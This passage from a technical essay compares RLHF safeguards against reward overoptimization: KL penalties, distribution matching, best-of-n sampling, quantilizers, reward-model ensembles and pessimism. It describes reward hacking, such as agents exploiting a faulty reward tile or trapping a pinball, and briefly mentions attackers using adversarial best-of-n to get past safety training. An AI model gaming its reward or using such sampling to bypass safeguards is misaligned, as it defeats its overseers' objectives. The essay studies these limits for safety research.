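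They support the first premise with a theoretical reason and a list of cases. In theory, the model that maximizes reward alone always gives the highest-scoring response, however thoroughly training has explored the alternatives. The cases are papers that report less fluent or more repetitive text after reward maximization, in tasks including translation, story generation, dialogue and code.

The theory only partly explains this loss of variety. The distribution-matching paper includes six tasks that give a reward of 1 to texts that meet a requirement, such as containing the word "amazing", and 0 to all others. Every text that meets the requirement gets the best score, so a model that produces many different texts of this kind is as optimal as one that repeats a single sentence. Plain reinforcement learning still lost variety on these tasks. The objective did not require that loss, so the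 cause must be in the training process.

Whether a collapse counts as failure also depends on the task. In a footnote, Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best one. They reply that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most *probable* output is often poor. The second reason is not relevant, because plain reinforcement learning converges on the output with the highest *reward*. Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models have often dropped the KL penalty to help the models learn, which is hard to reconcile with the first premise as a general rule.

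The main evidence for the second premise is *generative distributional control* (GDC), which Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced in 2021. The user first states what the trained model's output should look like as a whole, for example that every text should be about science and half of them should mention a woman. GDC then constructs the distribution that meets these requirements with the smallest possible divergence from the original model. It has the form

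p(y) ∝ ρ(y) e^(λ₁φ₁(y) + λ₂φ₂(y) + …)

where each φ is 1 if a text has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights λ are set so that each feature appears as often as required. Finally, GDC trains the model to minimize KL(p‖π), the opposite direction from the one that training with the KL penalty minimizes.

GDC's objective is not a reinforcement-learning objective, although its training step looks a lot like reinforcement learning. The model generates texts, and the algorithm makes each text more likely in proportion to P(y)/π(y), where P is the target before normalization. If this ratio were a reward, its average over the model's own texts would be the sum of P over all texts. That sum doesn't depend on the model, so training can't increase it.

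Korbak and colleagues compared GDC with plain reinforcement learning and with the KL penalty. They used OpenAI's small GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. Plain reinforcement learning satisfied the requirements quickly but moved far from the original model. The KL penalty limited the drift, but the texts still lost variety and training was very unstable. GDC stayed closest to the original model and kept the most variety.

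This supports the second premise for simple, exact requirements. Word lists and a ready-made sentiment classifier defined the tasks, and none used a reward model trained on human preferences. The experiments therefore don't show whether matching alone would do as well with the imperfect, exploitable rewards that RLHF has to use.

The paper improved GDC by subtracting a baseline from the weights, a standard reinforcement-learning technique for reducing noise in the updates. In small batches of 256 samples, the original GDC never got the word "amazing" into half of its texts, and the improved version did. The paper rightly presents this as a benefit of combining the two approaches, but using the baseline also means that "without RL" is true of the objective and only partly true of the algorithm.

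The results for the KL penalty weaken the conclusion. The same paper proves that training with the KL penalty is distribution matching, but here the model lost variety and trained badly. So matching a distribution can't be enough for success. Either the choice of target and the direction of the divergence also matter, or the algorithm does.

Even if both premises were always true, the conclusion would cover only part of what people mean by success. The target π* contains the reward. If every response had the same reward, π* would just be the reference model, and matching it perfectly would improve nothing. People prefer the trained model's summaries because of the reward, while the reference model in the target explains why the summaries stay fluent and varied. Korbak and colleagues are right that the method can be described without saying that it maximizes reward. But because J(π) equals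 a constant minus β KL(π‖π*), the two descriptions fit a KL-penalized run equally well, and no experiment on such a run could favour one. Their better argument is that matching a target distribution also describes methods like GDC, which can't be described as reward maximization.

### Closeness to the reference model: goal or tool?

The Bayesian derivation gives a reason for the penalty only to someone who wants the posterior. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should.

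If closeness is a tool, trainers should try to put what they want into the reward and optimize that. An agent that has to act should usually take the action that looks best given its beliefs, not choose at random among worse ones. On this view, staying close to a model of internet text is a stopgap. It may help a model keep exploring during training and slow its changes enough for the reward model to keep up, but other ways of limiting change could work equally well. Someone who wants ten different answers should reward variety directly, because there is no particular reason to think staying close to internet text is a good way to get variety.

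That last suggestion is harder to follow than it sounds, because a reward model normally scores one response at a time. Korbak and colleagues point out that a reward for single responses can't express a requirement like "half of the texts should mention a woman". Rewarding variety requires scoring several responses together, or scoring each one in light of the earlier ones, which is possible but is a different training set-up from ordinary RLHF.

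Staying close to the reference model is partly defensible because the reward may never be good enough to optimize fully. The reference model has learned a lot about how people write and reason, and a Bayesian would not abandon such a prior because of one unreliable source of evidence. If the policy stays close, the reward model only has to be accurate on text that resembles what the reference model produces. This makes the penalty important, but only as a tool, and a better reward model would make it less necessary.

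Hubinger and colleagues go further and want the conditional distribution for its own sake. Their plan needs the trained model to remain a predictor, and they fear that reward-based training could turn it into an agent with its own aims. The optimistic possibility, which they call the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, is that the trained model still behaves like the original predictor conditioned on some observation. In their view, staying close to the Bayesian conditional is what makes the method safe to use, so departing from it to gain more reward would defeat the purpose.

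The formula determines how probable each response should be on prompts where the reward is defined, but many conditions could produce the same responses there. For example, a model trained for helpfulness might be predicting a very helpful AI, an AI that only pretends to be helpful, or a text that happens to be helpful. These would probably lead to different behaviour on new prompts, and nothing in the derivation favours the first. Some rewards don't correspond to any clear condition. If people reward images for beauty, the model might learn to show a more beautiful world, or to show whatever appeals to the raters' taste.

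The two sides would act differently if the reward model became perfect. Those who regard closeness as a tool would lower β towards zero, since there would be nothing left to guard against, while those who want a conditioned predictor would leave β at whatever value the meaning of the reward requires. Korbak and colleagues side with the second group, since they say that even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly, they would not want a model that only ever gives the best response. That position is reasonable for a system that writes stories or offers several drafts, but much less convincing for one that has to find the shortest route through a maze.

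## Comparing a method with its formal model: best-of-n sampling and quantilization

The KL penalty and its Bayesian reading share a formula, so the dispute is about what that formula means. Best-of-n sampling and quantilization have different formulas and give different probabilities to the same responses. But when the quantilizer picks from the top 1/n of its distribution, both methods have the same limit on how much more likely any single response can become. The results about quantilizers that need only this limit carry over to best-of-n, but the others do not.

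### The quantilizer and its cost bound

Let ρ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, usually called the base distribution, and let U(a) be the action's expected utility. To define a *q-quantilizer*, we rank the actions from highest to lowest U, with ties in any order, and go down the list until their total probability reaches q. The action where this happens is the cut-off. The quantilizer takes each action above the cut-off with probability ρ(a)/q, takes the cut-off action with the remaining probability, and never takes any action below it.

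In the KL penalty example above, the reference model gave responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and C had the highest reward. For a 0.1-quantilizer, C fills half of the top tenth and part of B fills the other half, so each gets a probability of 0.5 and A gets none. When q is 1, the quantilizer matches the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer that can only take actions the base distribution might have produced.

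Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), zero or positive, that U leaves out. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probabilities. Since Q(a) never exceeds ρ(a)/q,

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ ρ(a) c(a)

A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times as high. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the costs are.

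Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal under certain conditions. The designer knows U and the base distribution. The cost function is unknown and could be any non-negative function, except that its average under the base distribution is at most some number k. Among all strategies that keep the expected cost within 1/q times the base cost, whatever the cost function turns out to be, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility. The proof takes two steps:

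1. Suppose a strategy takes some action with probability above ρ(a)/q. If that action is the only costly one, the expected cost exceeds the limit. A strategy that is safe for every cost function must therefore respect the cap on every action.
2. Under the cap, the way to get the most utility is to give the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probability runs out. The result is the quantilizer.

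It follows that the expected true value, utility minus hidden cost, is at least the quantilizer's expected utility minus k/q.

The condition that costs are never negative is important. It means that an action can be worse than U indicates but never better. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyzes what happens without this condition. If actions can be better or worse than U indicates by any amount, every strategy except exact imitation of the base distribution can do arbitrarily badly. If they can be much better but only slightly worse, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing, never from a quantilizer in between.

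The theorem also assumes that the designer knows nothing else about the costs. A designer who knows that the utility estimate gets less reliable towards the top of the ranking may do better by cutting off the very top as well as the bottom. Experiments on overoptimization suggest that reward models often have this kind of error, so developers know somewhat more than the theorem assumes.

### The distribution of best-of-n

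To compare best-of-n with a quantilizer, replace each response's reward with its percentile u among the reference model's responses, so that a response at 0.9 beats 90% of them. If ties are rare, the percentile of a random response is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

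f(u) = n uⁿ⁻¹

This density is highest at u = 1, where it equals n. Best-of-n sampling therefore makes no response more than n times as likely as it was before, which is the same limit that a quantilizer with q = 1/n imposes.

For cases where responses can repeat, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) instead give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given response in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. This is the chance that all n draws rank at or below that response, minus the chance that all n rank strictly below it. With n = 10, the probabilities for A, B and C are 0.03, 0.57 and 0.40, compared with 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

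A shorter proof of the cap starts from the fact that best-of-n can only return a response it has drawn. The chance of drawing a particular response at least once in n attempts is at most n times its probability, and the same holds for any group of responses. If 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's responses is harmful, best-of-16 returns a harmful response at most about 16 times in 10,000.

The short proof doesn't involve the reward model, so the cap would hold even if someone chose among the 16 responses by coin flips or deliberately looked for harmful ones. Beirami and colleagues cite attacks that do the latter, using best-of-n with an adversarial reward to get around a model's safety training. An attacker who draws 10,000 responses has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of a kind that occurs once in 10,000.

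### Best-of-16 and the matching quantilizer

| | Best-of-16 | 1/16-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any response's probability | 16 times | 16 times |
| Divergence from the reference model | 1.84 nats | 2.77 nats |
| Mean percentile | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Chance of returning a response from the top 0.1% | 1.59% | 1.60% |
| Chance of returning a response from the top 1% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
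| Chance of returning a response from below the top sixteenth | 35.6% | 0 |

The quantilizer makes every response it can return exactly 16 times as likely, so its divergence is log 16, and its mean percentile is the midpoint of the top sixteenth. For best-of-n, the mean percentile is n/(n + 1) and the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The two distributions differ mostly in the lower part of the ranking. More than a third of the time, none of the 16 draws lands in the top sixteenth, so best-of-16 returns an output the quantilizer would exclude. The distributions are nearly identical at the very top. So if the reward model's worst mistakes are among its highest scores, best-of-16 is about as likely to return one as the quantilizer is, even though its divergence is a third lower.

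The quantilizer's optimality doesn't carry over to best-of-n sampling. With the same cap of 16, the quantilizer returns better-ranked responses on average than best-of-16. A quantilizer with q = 2/17 has the same mean percentile as best-of-16, but makes no response more than 8.5 times likelier. By Taylor's standard, best-of-16 therefore takes nearly twice the risk needed to reach that average.

Developers could get closer to the quantilizer by drawing more responses and picking at random from several of the best. If they draw 160 and return a random one of the top ten, the cap is still 16, because each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being returned. The mean percentile rises to 0.966, but the model has to generate ten times as many responses.

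An exact quantilizer can take less computation than that. Beirami and colleagues analyse *rewind-and-repeat*, which draws responses one at a time and stops at the first whose reward reaches a threshold. If one response in 16 reaches the threshold, this procedure is exactly the 1/16-quantilizer, and it takes 16 draws on average, the same as best-of-16. They note that it raises reward more than best-of-n does for a given amount of computation.

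But the threshold has to be right for each prompt. If all prompts shared one threshold, perhaps only one response in 10,000 would pass on a hard prompt, and the cap for that prompt would be 10,000. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for choosing a single response from a language model.

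### What best-of-n does optimize

Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n, the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time, and the true divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps increasing with n.

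The formula is inaccurate when the same response is likely to recur among the n draws. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ = one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is accurate for most long, open-ended responses. It fails when the reference model gives the returned response a probability well above 1/n. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was loose at about 20 samples for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

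So if anything, published comparisons that used the formula overstated how far best-of-n drifts. The cap of n still holds, because the short proof allows for repeated draws.

Best-of-n is good at keeping divergence low. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, measured performance by win rate, the chance that a response from the new distribution beats one from the reference model. Ties aside, the win rate equals the mean percentile. They found that the distribution with the highest win rate for a given divergence is proportional to ρ(y)e^(cu), where u is the percentile of y and c depends on the divergence allowed. This is the optimal model under the KL penalty, with the percentile in place of the reward.

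Best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. If rewards are continuous, the gap is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point, and it shrinks as n grows. At the divergence of best-of-16, the formula of Gui and colleagues gives a best possible win rate of 0.9413, compared with 0.9412 for best-of-16 and 0.920 for a quantilizer. So best-of-n is better than the quantilizer for a given divergence, although the quantilizer is better for a given cap.

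*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) connects best-of-n to the KL penalty in another way. For responses of length m, choosing the best of e^(mδ) samples becomes equivalent to the optimum of KL-constrained reinforcement learning as m grows. The number of samples has to grow exponentially with length, so at δ = 0.1, a response of 100 tokens would need about 22,000 samples. Best-of-n also arguably approximates the Bayesian posterior, which is a reason not to make too much of its resemblance to any one theory.

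The two methods are optimal in different senses. Gui and colleagues treat the reward as the true measure of quality and ask how to gain as much of it as possible while changing the model only slightly. Their analysis leaves out harms that the reward doesn't measure. If the reward model overrates padded answers, best-of-n will return padded answers and still have an excellent win rate as scored by that reward model. The quantilizer theorem allows for the utility being wrong and limits the resulting damage. Someone who hears that both methods are "optimal" could easily mistake the result about win rates for a safety guarantee.

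The divergence has limits even as a measure of how much a model has changed. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that the estimated divergence did not reflect. In their view, one advantage of best-of-n is that it keeps the divergence low without requiring an estimate of it.

### What the guarantee requires

The cost bound multiplies the base distribution's risk, so that risk has to be small already. Nobody knows how to write down a distribution of actions that is safe to sample from many times. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human text and prompting it to describe what a good person would do. However, the model may imitate someone who only believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person would make the output more useful but also more likely to be dangerous.

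The base rate of harm also varies with the prompt. Suppose 5% of the reference model's responses to some adversarial prompt are harmful. The cap for best-of-16 is then 80%, and if the reward model prefers the harmful responses, 56% of the responses it selects will be harmful. A rate of 1 in 10,000 averaged over ordinary prompts does not limit the harm on that prompt.

The assumption that costs are never negative is also a problem for reward models, which underrate some responses and overrate others. Carey extended Taylor's guarantee to cases where the true value can exceed the utility by up to c points. The algebra relies only on the cap, so the extended guarantee also applies to best-of-n. With n = 16, the expected true value can fall short of the expected reward by as much as 16k + 15c.

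If a reward model is right on average for the reference model's responses (k = 0) and never underrates a response by more than one point (c = 1), the guarantee allows a shortfall of 15 points. On the usual scale for reward models, a 15-point gap corresponds to odds of about three million to one that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, so the guarantee is true but useless here. It works much better for a yes-or-no harm, which can't be negative.

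MIRI also reported that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, if the base distribution consists of bold investments whose losses and gains roughly cancel out, a quantilizer could multiply the losses by 1/q without multiplying the gains. The base distribution's small net cost would then not indicate how well the quantilizer would do.

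In his forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey asks which real tasks might satisfy the assumptions. A small improvement on human performance would have to be enough, and people would have to express everything important in either the utility function or the demonstrations. Utility would also have to rise steeply enough near the top to make leaving the base distribution worthwhile. Carey leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

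### Repeated choices and chained rounds

The cap applies to one choice from one base distribution. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in a row and uses best-of-16 for each. If every decision has its own cost and earlier choices don't affect later ones, the total expected cost rises at most 16-fold, because the expected cost of each decision does. But some harms depend on a combination of steps, such as ten pieces of code that are harmless individually and destructive together. The probability of a particular sequence of ten steps can rise by a factor of 16¹⁰, about a trillion.

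The fix is to generate complete sequences of actions and choose among those, which brings the factor back to 16. This often takes a lot of compute and is sometimes impossible, since an agent can't send 16 versions of an email and then decide which one to have sent. There is also a reason to select in smaller steps. Beirami and colleagues discuss a version of best-of-n that selects block by block within a response, and say it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with an n ten times smaller. But choosing the best of four in each of ten blocks gives a worst-case factor of about a million.

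Chaining rounds of training has the same effect. Suppose developers train a model to imitate the output of best-of-16, then use the new model as the reference for the next round, for four rounds in total. Each round has a cap of 16 and a divergence of 1.84 nats relative to the model before it, but the cap relative to the original model is 16⁴, or 65,536.

If the reward model stays the same and the imitation is perfect, this worst case occurs at the top of the ranking, because repeatedly selecting the best response amounts to taking the best of 65,536 draws from the original model. A harmful response that the original model produced once in 10,000 draws, and that the reward model ranks highest, would then make up 99.9% of the output.

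Adding up the divergences from each round understates the divergence from the original model. Four rounds of 1.84 nats add up to 7.3, but the actual divergence is 10.1. To keep the guarantee, developers would have to measure the divergence from the original model after every round and limit it.

### Alignment ideas "implemented by accident"

Some people on alignment forums claim that the KL penalty is also a form of quantilization, and a more elegant one, because developers start from a distribution they consider reasonably safe and optimize away from it by a limited amount. They say developers added the penalty because text degenerated without it, so an old alignment idea is now "implemented by accident".

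The claim also covers *myopia*, the idea of rewarding an AI only for short-term results so that it has no reason to steer the longer-term future. Developers often end a training episode after a single reply, so training never rewards a reply for its effect on the user's later messages. They probably do this because it is hard to tell which action led to the reward in a long episode.

This account of the history is partly right. Ziegler and colleagues did want coherent text, and they did not mention quantilizers. But they also worried that the reward model would stop being valid, which is close to the worry that motivated Taylor, and the full penalty came from control theory. Developers did not arrive at the idea of limiting optimization by accident, even if they did not get it from MIRI.

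The mathematics is a bigger problem for the claim. Capping every response at 1/q times its reference probability keeps the divergence within log(1/q), but a model can stay within that limit and still make some responses far more than 1/q times likelier. For example, a model could give a probability of 10% to a response that the reference model would produce once in a billion times, and otherwise behave like the reference model. Its divergence would be only 1.75 nats, less than that of best-of-16, although that response would be a hundred million times likelier.

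With β at 0.1, this model maximizes the penalized objective if the reward model scores that response about 1.85 points above all the others. Real training would probably not sample such a rare response, so the danger is smaller than the formula allows. But that protection comes from the difficulty of the search, and no theorem about quantilizers applies to it.

The penalty does avoid one failure that Carey describes. If an agent picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of utility and similarity to the demonstrations, its losses can be unlimited, because that action may do huge hidden harm. The simple reward that Jaques and colleagues tried first has this weakness, and the entropy term in the full penalty corrects it.

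Even those who make the claim concede that chaining training stages undermines it. Developers can penalize each stage for moving away from the previous stage's model, and every stage can pass its own test while the total drift keeps growing. Some recent recipes have no penalty at all, and developers who adopted the penalty for convenience have no reason to keep it when it gets in their way.

The claim leaves out a connection between myopia and quantilization. The quantilizer's guarantee holds only for single, independent choices, and training on one-reply episodes treats each reply as such a choice. In use, however, the replies form a conversation, and each reply influences the next. When an episode covers a whole task with dozens of tool calls, the training isn't myopic within the task either.

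### Experiments with quantilizers

Most of the experimental evidence comes from small environments. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), agents moved around a grid where most goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and one faulty tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard Q-learning agent collected a high displayed reward but a low true reward. The quantilizing agent collected a similar displayed reward and a much higher, though more variable, true reward. The best setting for the quantilizer depended on how many goal tiles there were, which a designer might not know in advance.

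Carey tested quantilizers on three harder tasks, each with a misleading reward. In Mountain Car, a car had to get out of a valley but was rewarded for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to travel but was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score, which a player can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction of several hundred to several thousand human attempts.

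The quantilizers beat the agents trained purely on the misleading reward in all three games. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation of the human players in Hopper, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous, since imitation was one of the baselines.

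The theory did not predict where quantilizing would help. The quantilizers did best in Hopper, but only Video Pinball met the condition for a guarantee, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score. Carey points out that his agents only approximated a quantilizer and learned from a limited sample of human play, so the results don't contradict the theorem. But they make it doubtful that the theorem explains when the method works.

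Nobody seems to have published a 2025 or 2026 experiment that runs a quantilizer on a language model under that name. Some of the evidence may appear under other names. Carey mentions researchers who independently rediscovered quantilization in 2017 while working on planning, and Beirami and colleagues cite recent work that uses rewind-and-repeat or a blockwise variant of it.

The closest recent result is from *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), which counted how often best-of-n returned a response that was the best of its batch but still below a minimum standard. These failures more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. The bound allows up to a 32-fold increase, so the result is consistent with it but hardly tests it.

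The remedy proposed there is to let annotators reject every candidate, so that the reward model learns which responses are acceptable as well as which are better. Quantilizers have the same weakness as best-of-n because both rely on rankings, and the top sixteenth of a bad distribution may still be bad.

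## Reading cautious use of a reward model as pessimism

A quantilizer's cost bound holds no matter where the utility estimate is wrong. Pessimism needs more input, because someone has to specify which reward functions could still be true before choosing the option that does best under the worst of them.

Theorists have used pessimism to justify at least three practices in language model training. Some developers score responses with several reward models and take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Some keep a *supervised loss* during RLHF, training the model to imitate given text while also training it on preferences. Others keep n small in best-of-n sampling. These practices have different histories, and the theory fits some better than others.

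### Two versions of pessimism

Let S be the set of reward functions consistent with the data. The *maximin* version of pessimism chooses the distribution π that solves

max over π of [ min over r in S of Σ π(y) r(y) ]

The *lower confidence bound* version works on single responses. It starts from a reward estimate r̂(y) and a margin b(y) wide enough that the true reward r*(y) is almost certainly within b(y) of the estimate. It then picks the response with the highest r̂(y) − b(y).

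The two versions can lead to different choices. Suppose two reward functions remain plausible. One gives response A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 2, the other does the reverse, and both give C 0.9. The lower-bound version picks C, since A and B might each be worth 0. The maximin version picks A or B by coin flip, which earns 1 on average whichever function is true.

Both come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. An action that is rare in the records may look excellent by chance, and the agent never gets to find out. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, credit the guarantees to this field and cite 2021 papers by Jin, by Rashidinejad and by their co-authors. The core of the argument is short. If ŷ is the response with the highest lower bound and y is any other response, then

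r*(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − b(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y) − b(y) ≥ r*(y) − 2b(y)

So the chosen response is at most 2b(y) worse than y, a bound that depends only on the uncertainty about y. Choosing by r̂ alone gives a weaker bound, b(y) + b(ŷ). Here b(ŷ) may be huge, because a response whose score is mostly error has a good chance of scoring highest. The pessimistic guarantee is strong when the data cover the good responses well, but it gives almost no assurance relative to good responses that the data don't cover.

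### Taking the minimum over several reward models

Suppose four reward models score three responses:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 1.64 |
| C | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.60 |

Between A and B alone, the mean picks B and the minimum picks A. The variance-penalized mean also picks A at a weight of 0.5, but would pick B at 0.1. Whether A is the better choice depends on why the third model scores B so low. A is better if that model alone detected an invented citation in B, but worse by well over a point if it wrongly marked down a good answer.

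We can add a reply, C, that is long and confident but doesn't answer the question. Its true reward is 1.0, but all four models overrate it by about the same amount, so every rule in the table picks it. The models agree on C as closely as they do on A, so a method that looks for disagreement can't detect the error. The true reward function lies outside the set over which the minimum is taken, so the theory's guarantee doesn't apply.

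Two reward models can agree on every comparison even if their scores differ by a constant. If we add 5 to all of Model 3's scores, its preferences stay the same, but the minimum for A becomes 2.0 and the minimum for B becomes 3.3, so the cautious rule now prefers B to A. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes minimums and medians meaningless. They fixed it by adding a small term to reward-model training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

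### What the ensemble experiments found

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was probably the first study of using ensembles against overoptimization in language models. The team reused the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a language model of 1.4 billion, and proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies that shared a pretrained model and training data and differed only in random seed. In half the experiments, they also flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

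The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The plain mean showed overoptimization with noisy labels, but the minimum and the variance-penalized mean showed none with either kind of label.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.01 eliminated the rest without visibly reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization took a penalty twenty times larger, and performance fell considerably.

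One measurement directly supports the pessimistic explanation. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold while the model trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% when the team penalized variance. Training on the mean apparently let the model drift towards responses that some of the reward models overrated. But the mean is not a cautious rule, as Coste and colleagues acknowledge, and the improvements of up to 30% and 75% apply to all three rules. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from averaging out noise rather than from pessimism.

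Like the KL penalty, this practice came from another field, so it isn't a retrofit. Coste and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on ensembles and cited offline reinforcement learning papers from 2020 and 2021 for the variance penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. On ordinary test data, the 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate. For the largest size, accuracy on the Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half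 the time on the Reddit and dialogue tasks.

Reward models that shared pretraining also shared more errors, and each overrated the outputs that the others scored highest. This may explain the negative result that Gleave and Irving (2022) got with reward ensembles. Ensembles with different pretraining did better than ensembles with different fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. But shared errors remained even in the more varied ensembles, and they led to real cases of response C: models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

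Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the minimum and found it worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Of these, the minimum matches the theory most closely, so the result counts against the claim that ensembles work because they are pessimistic. It contradicts Coste and colleagues less than it seems to, because they used synthetic labels. Randomly flipped labels contain no consistent bias for all five models to learn, unlike labels from people who prefer long answers.

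Later work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several approaches, including ensembles that share most of one network and differ only in small added parts, and reward models built from many specialized components. Another approach averages the parameters of several reward models into one model. This may make the scores more reliable, but it leaves only one score per response, so there is no disagreement to penalize. Sharing more of the network saves compute, but if Eisenstein and colleagues are right, it also makes the members' errors more alike.

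### The supervised loss as a retrofit

Of the three habits, adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss is the clearest case of a practice justified after the fact. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF: Your SFT Loss is Implicitly an Adversarial Regularizer*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive this loss from pessimism. They cite two earlier 2024 papers, one by Pal and co-authors and one by Hong and co-authors, that had already combined such a loss with preference training, and they say nobody had yet explained in theory why it helps.

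Their derivation concerns *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It relies on the formula for the optimal model under the KL penalty. If the optimal model is proportional to ρ(y)e^(r(y)/β), then the reward must equal β log [π(y)/ρ(y)] plus a constant, so one can read a reward function off any trained model. The argument goes roughly as follows:

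1. The language model π tries to maximize L(r) + η [ E_π r − E_μ r − β KL(π‖ρ) ], and an adversary who picks the reward function r tries to minimize it. L(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons, E_π r is the average reward of π, μ is a baseline such as the preferred responses in the data, and η sets how freely the adversary can depart from the data.
2. Under some regularity conditions, the two players can move in the opposite order, so that r comes first.
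3. For a given r, the best π is the optimal model above, and the bracket becomes β log Z − E_μ r.
4. Writing r in terms of that optimal model cancels log Z. Up to a constant, the bracket is now −β E_μ log π(y), the loss for imitating the baseline's responses.

The remaining objective is the DPO loss plus a supervised loss with weight ηβ. In the paper's toy example, the reference model gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is a preference for a over b. DPO drives the probability of b to zero but doesn't determine how that probability is divided between a and c, so a model that splits its answers evenly between a and the worthless c is also optimal under DPO. Adding the supervised loss on a rules this model out.

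The equivalence claim is sound for this combination. The trained model is guaranteed to come close to any model whose responses the comparisons cover well, with a gap that halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. A simpler alternative to the explanatory claim is that imitating good responses keeps probability on them. The toy example fits both explanations equally well. The theory could deserve more credit if developers could use it to decide which responses to imitate, but Liu and colleagues allow either the preferred responses or those of the initial model.

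The derivation by Liu and colleagues justifies a close relative of the method used two years earlier for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training also included a supervised term. The InstructGPT team added that term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse on public language benchmarks, and they wanted to repair the damage. They also trained on ordinary pretraining text, not on preferred responses, and their reward model was already fixed when the term came in, so no adversary could still adjust it.

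### Why a large n is risky

Nobody needs a theory to keep n small, since developers can see the results get worse. But pessimism gives an unusually precise account of why this happens. Suppose we know only that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the reference model's responses, is at most ε². If rewards can take any value, the least favourable reward function gives a distribution π an average true reward of

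E_π r̂ − ε √C(π), where C(π) = Σ π(y)² / ρ(y)

C(π) is the *coverage coefficient*, and a high value means that the reference model seldom produces the responses that π favours. The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The least favourable function concentrates its errors on the responses whose probabilities π has raised most.

For best-of-n with continuous rewards, the coefficient is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. Suppose the reward model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.3:

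| n | Average score of the winner | Largest possible shortfall | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.71 | −3.47 |

The winner's score grows very slowly with n and the shortfall grows with the square root of n, so a pessimist who could only choose n would choose a value near 16. This value doesn't predict where real performance will peak, because real errors are seldom arranged in the worst way.

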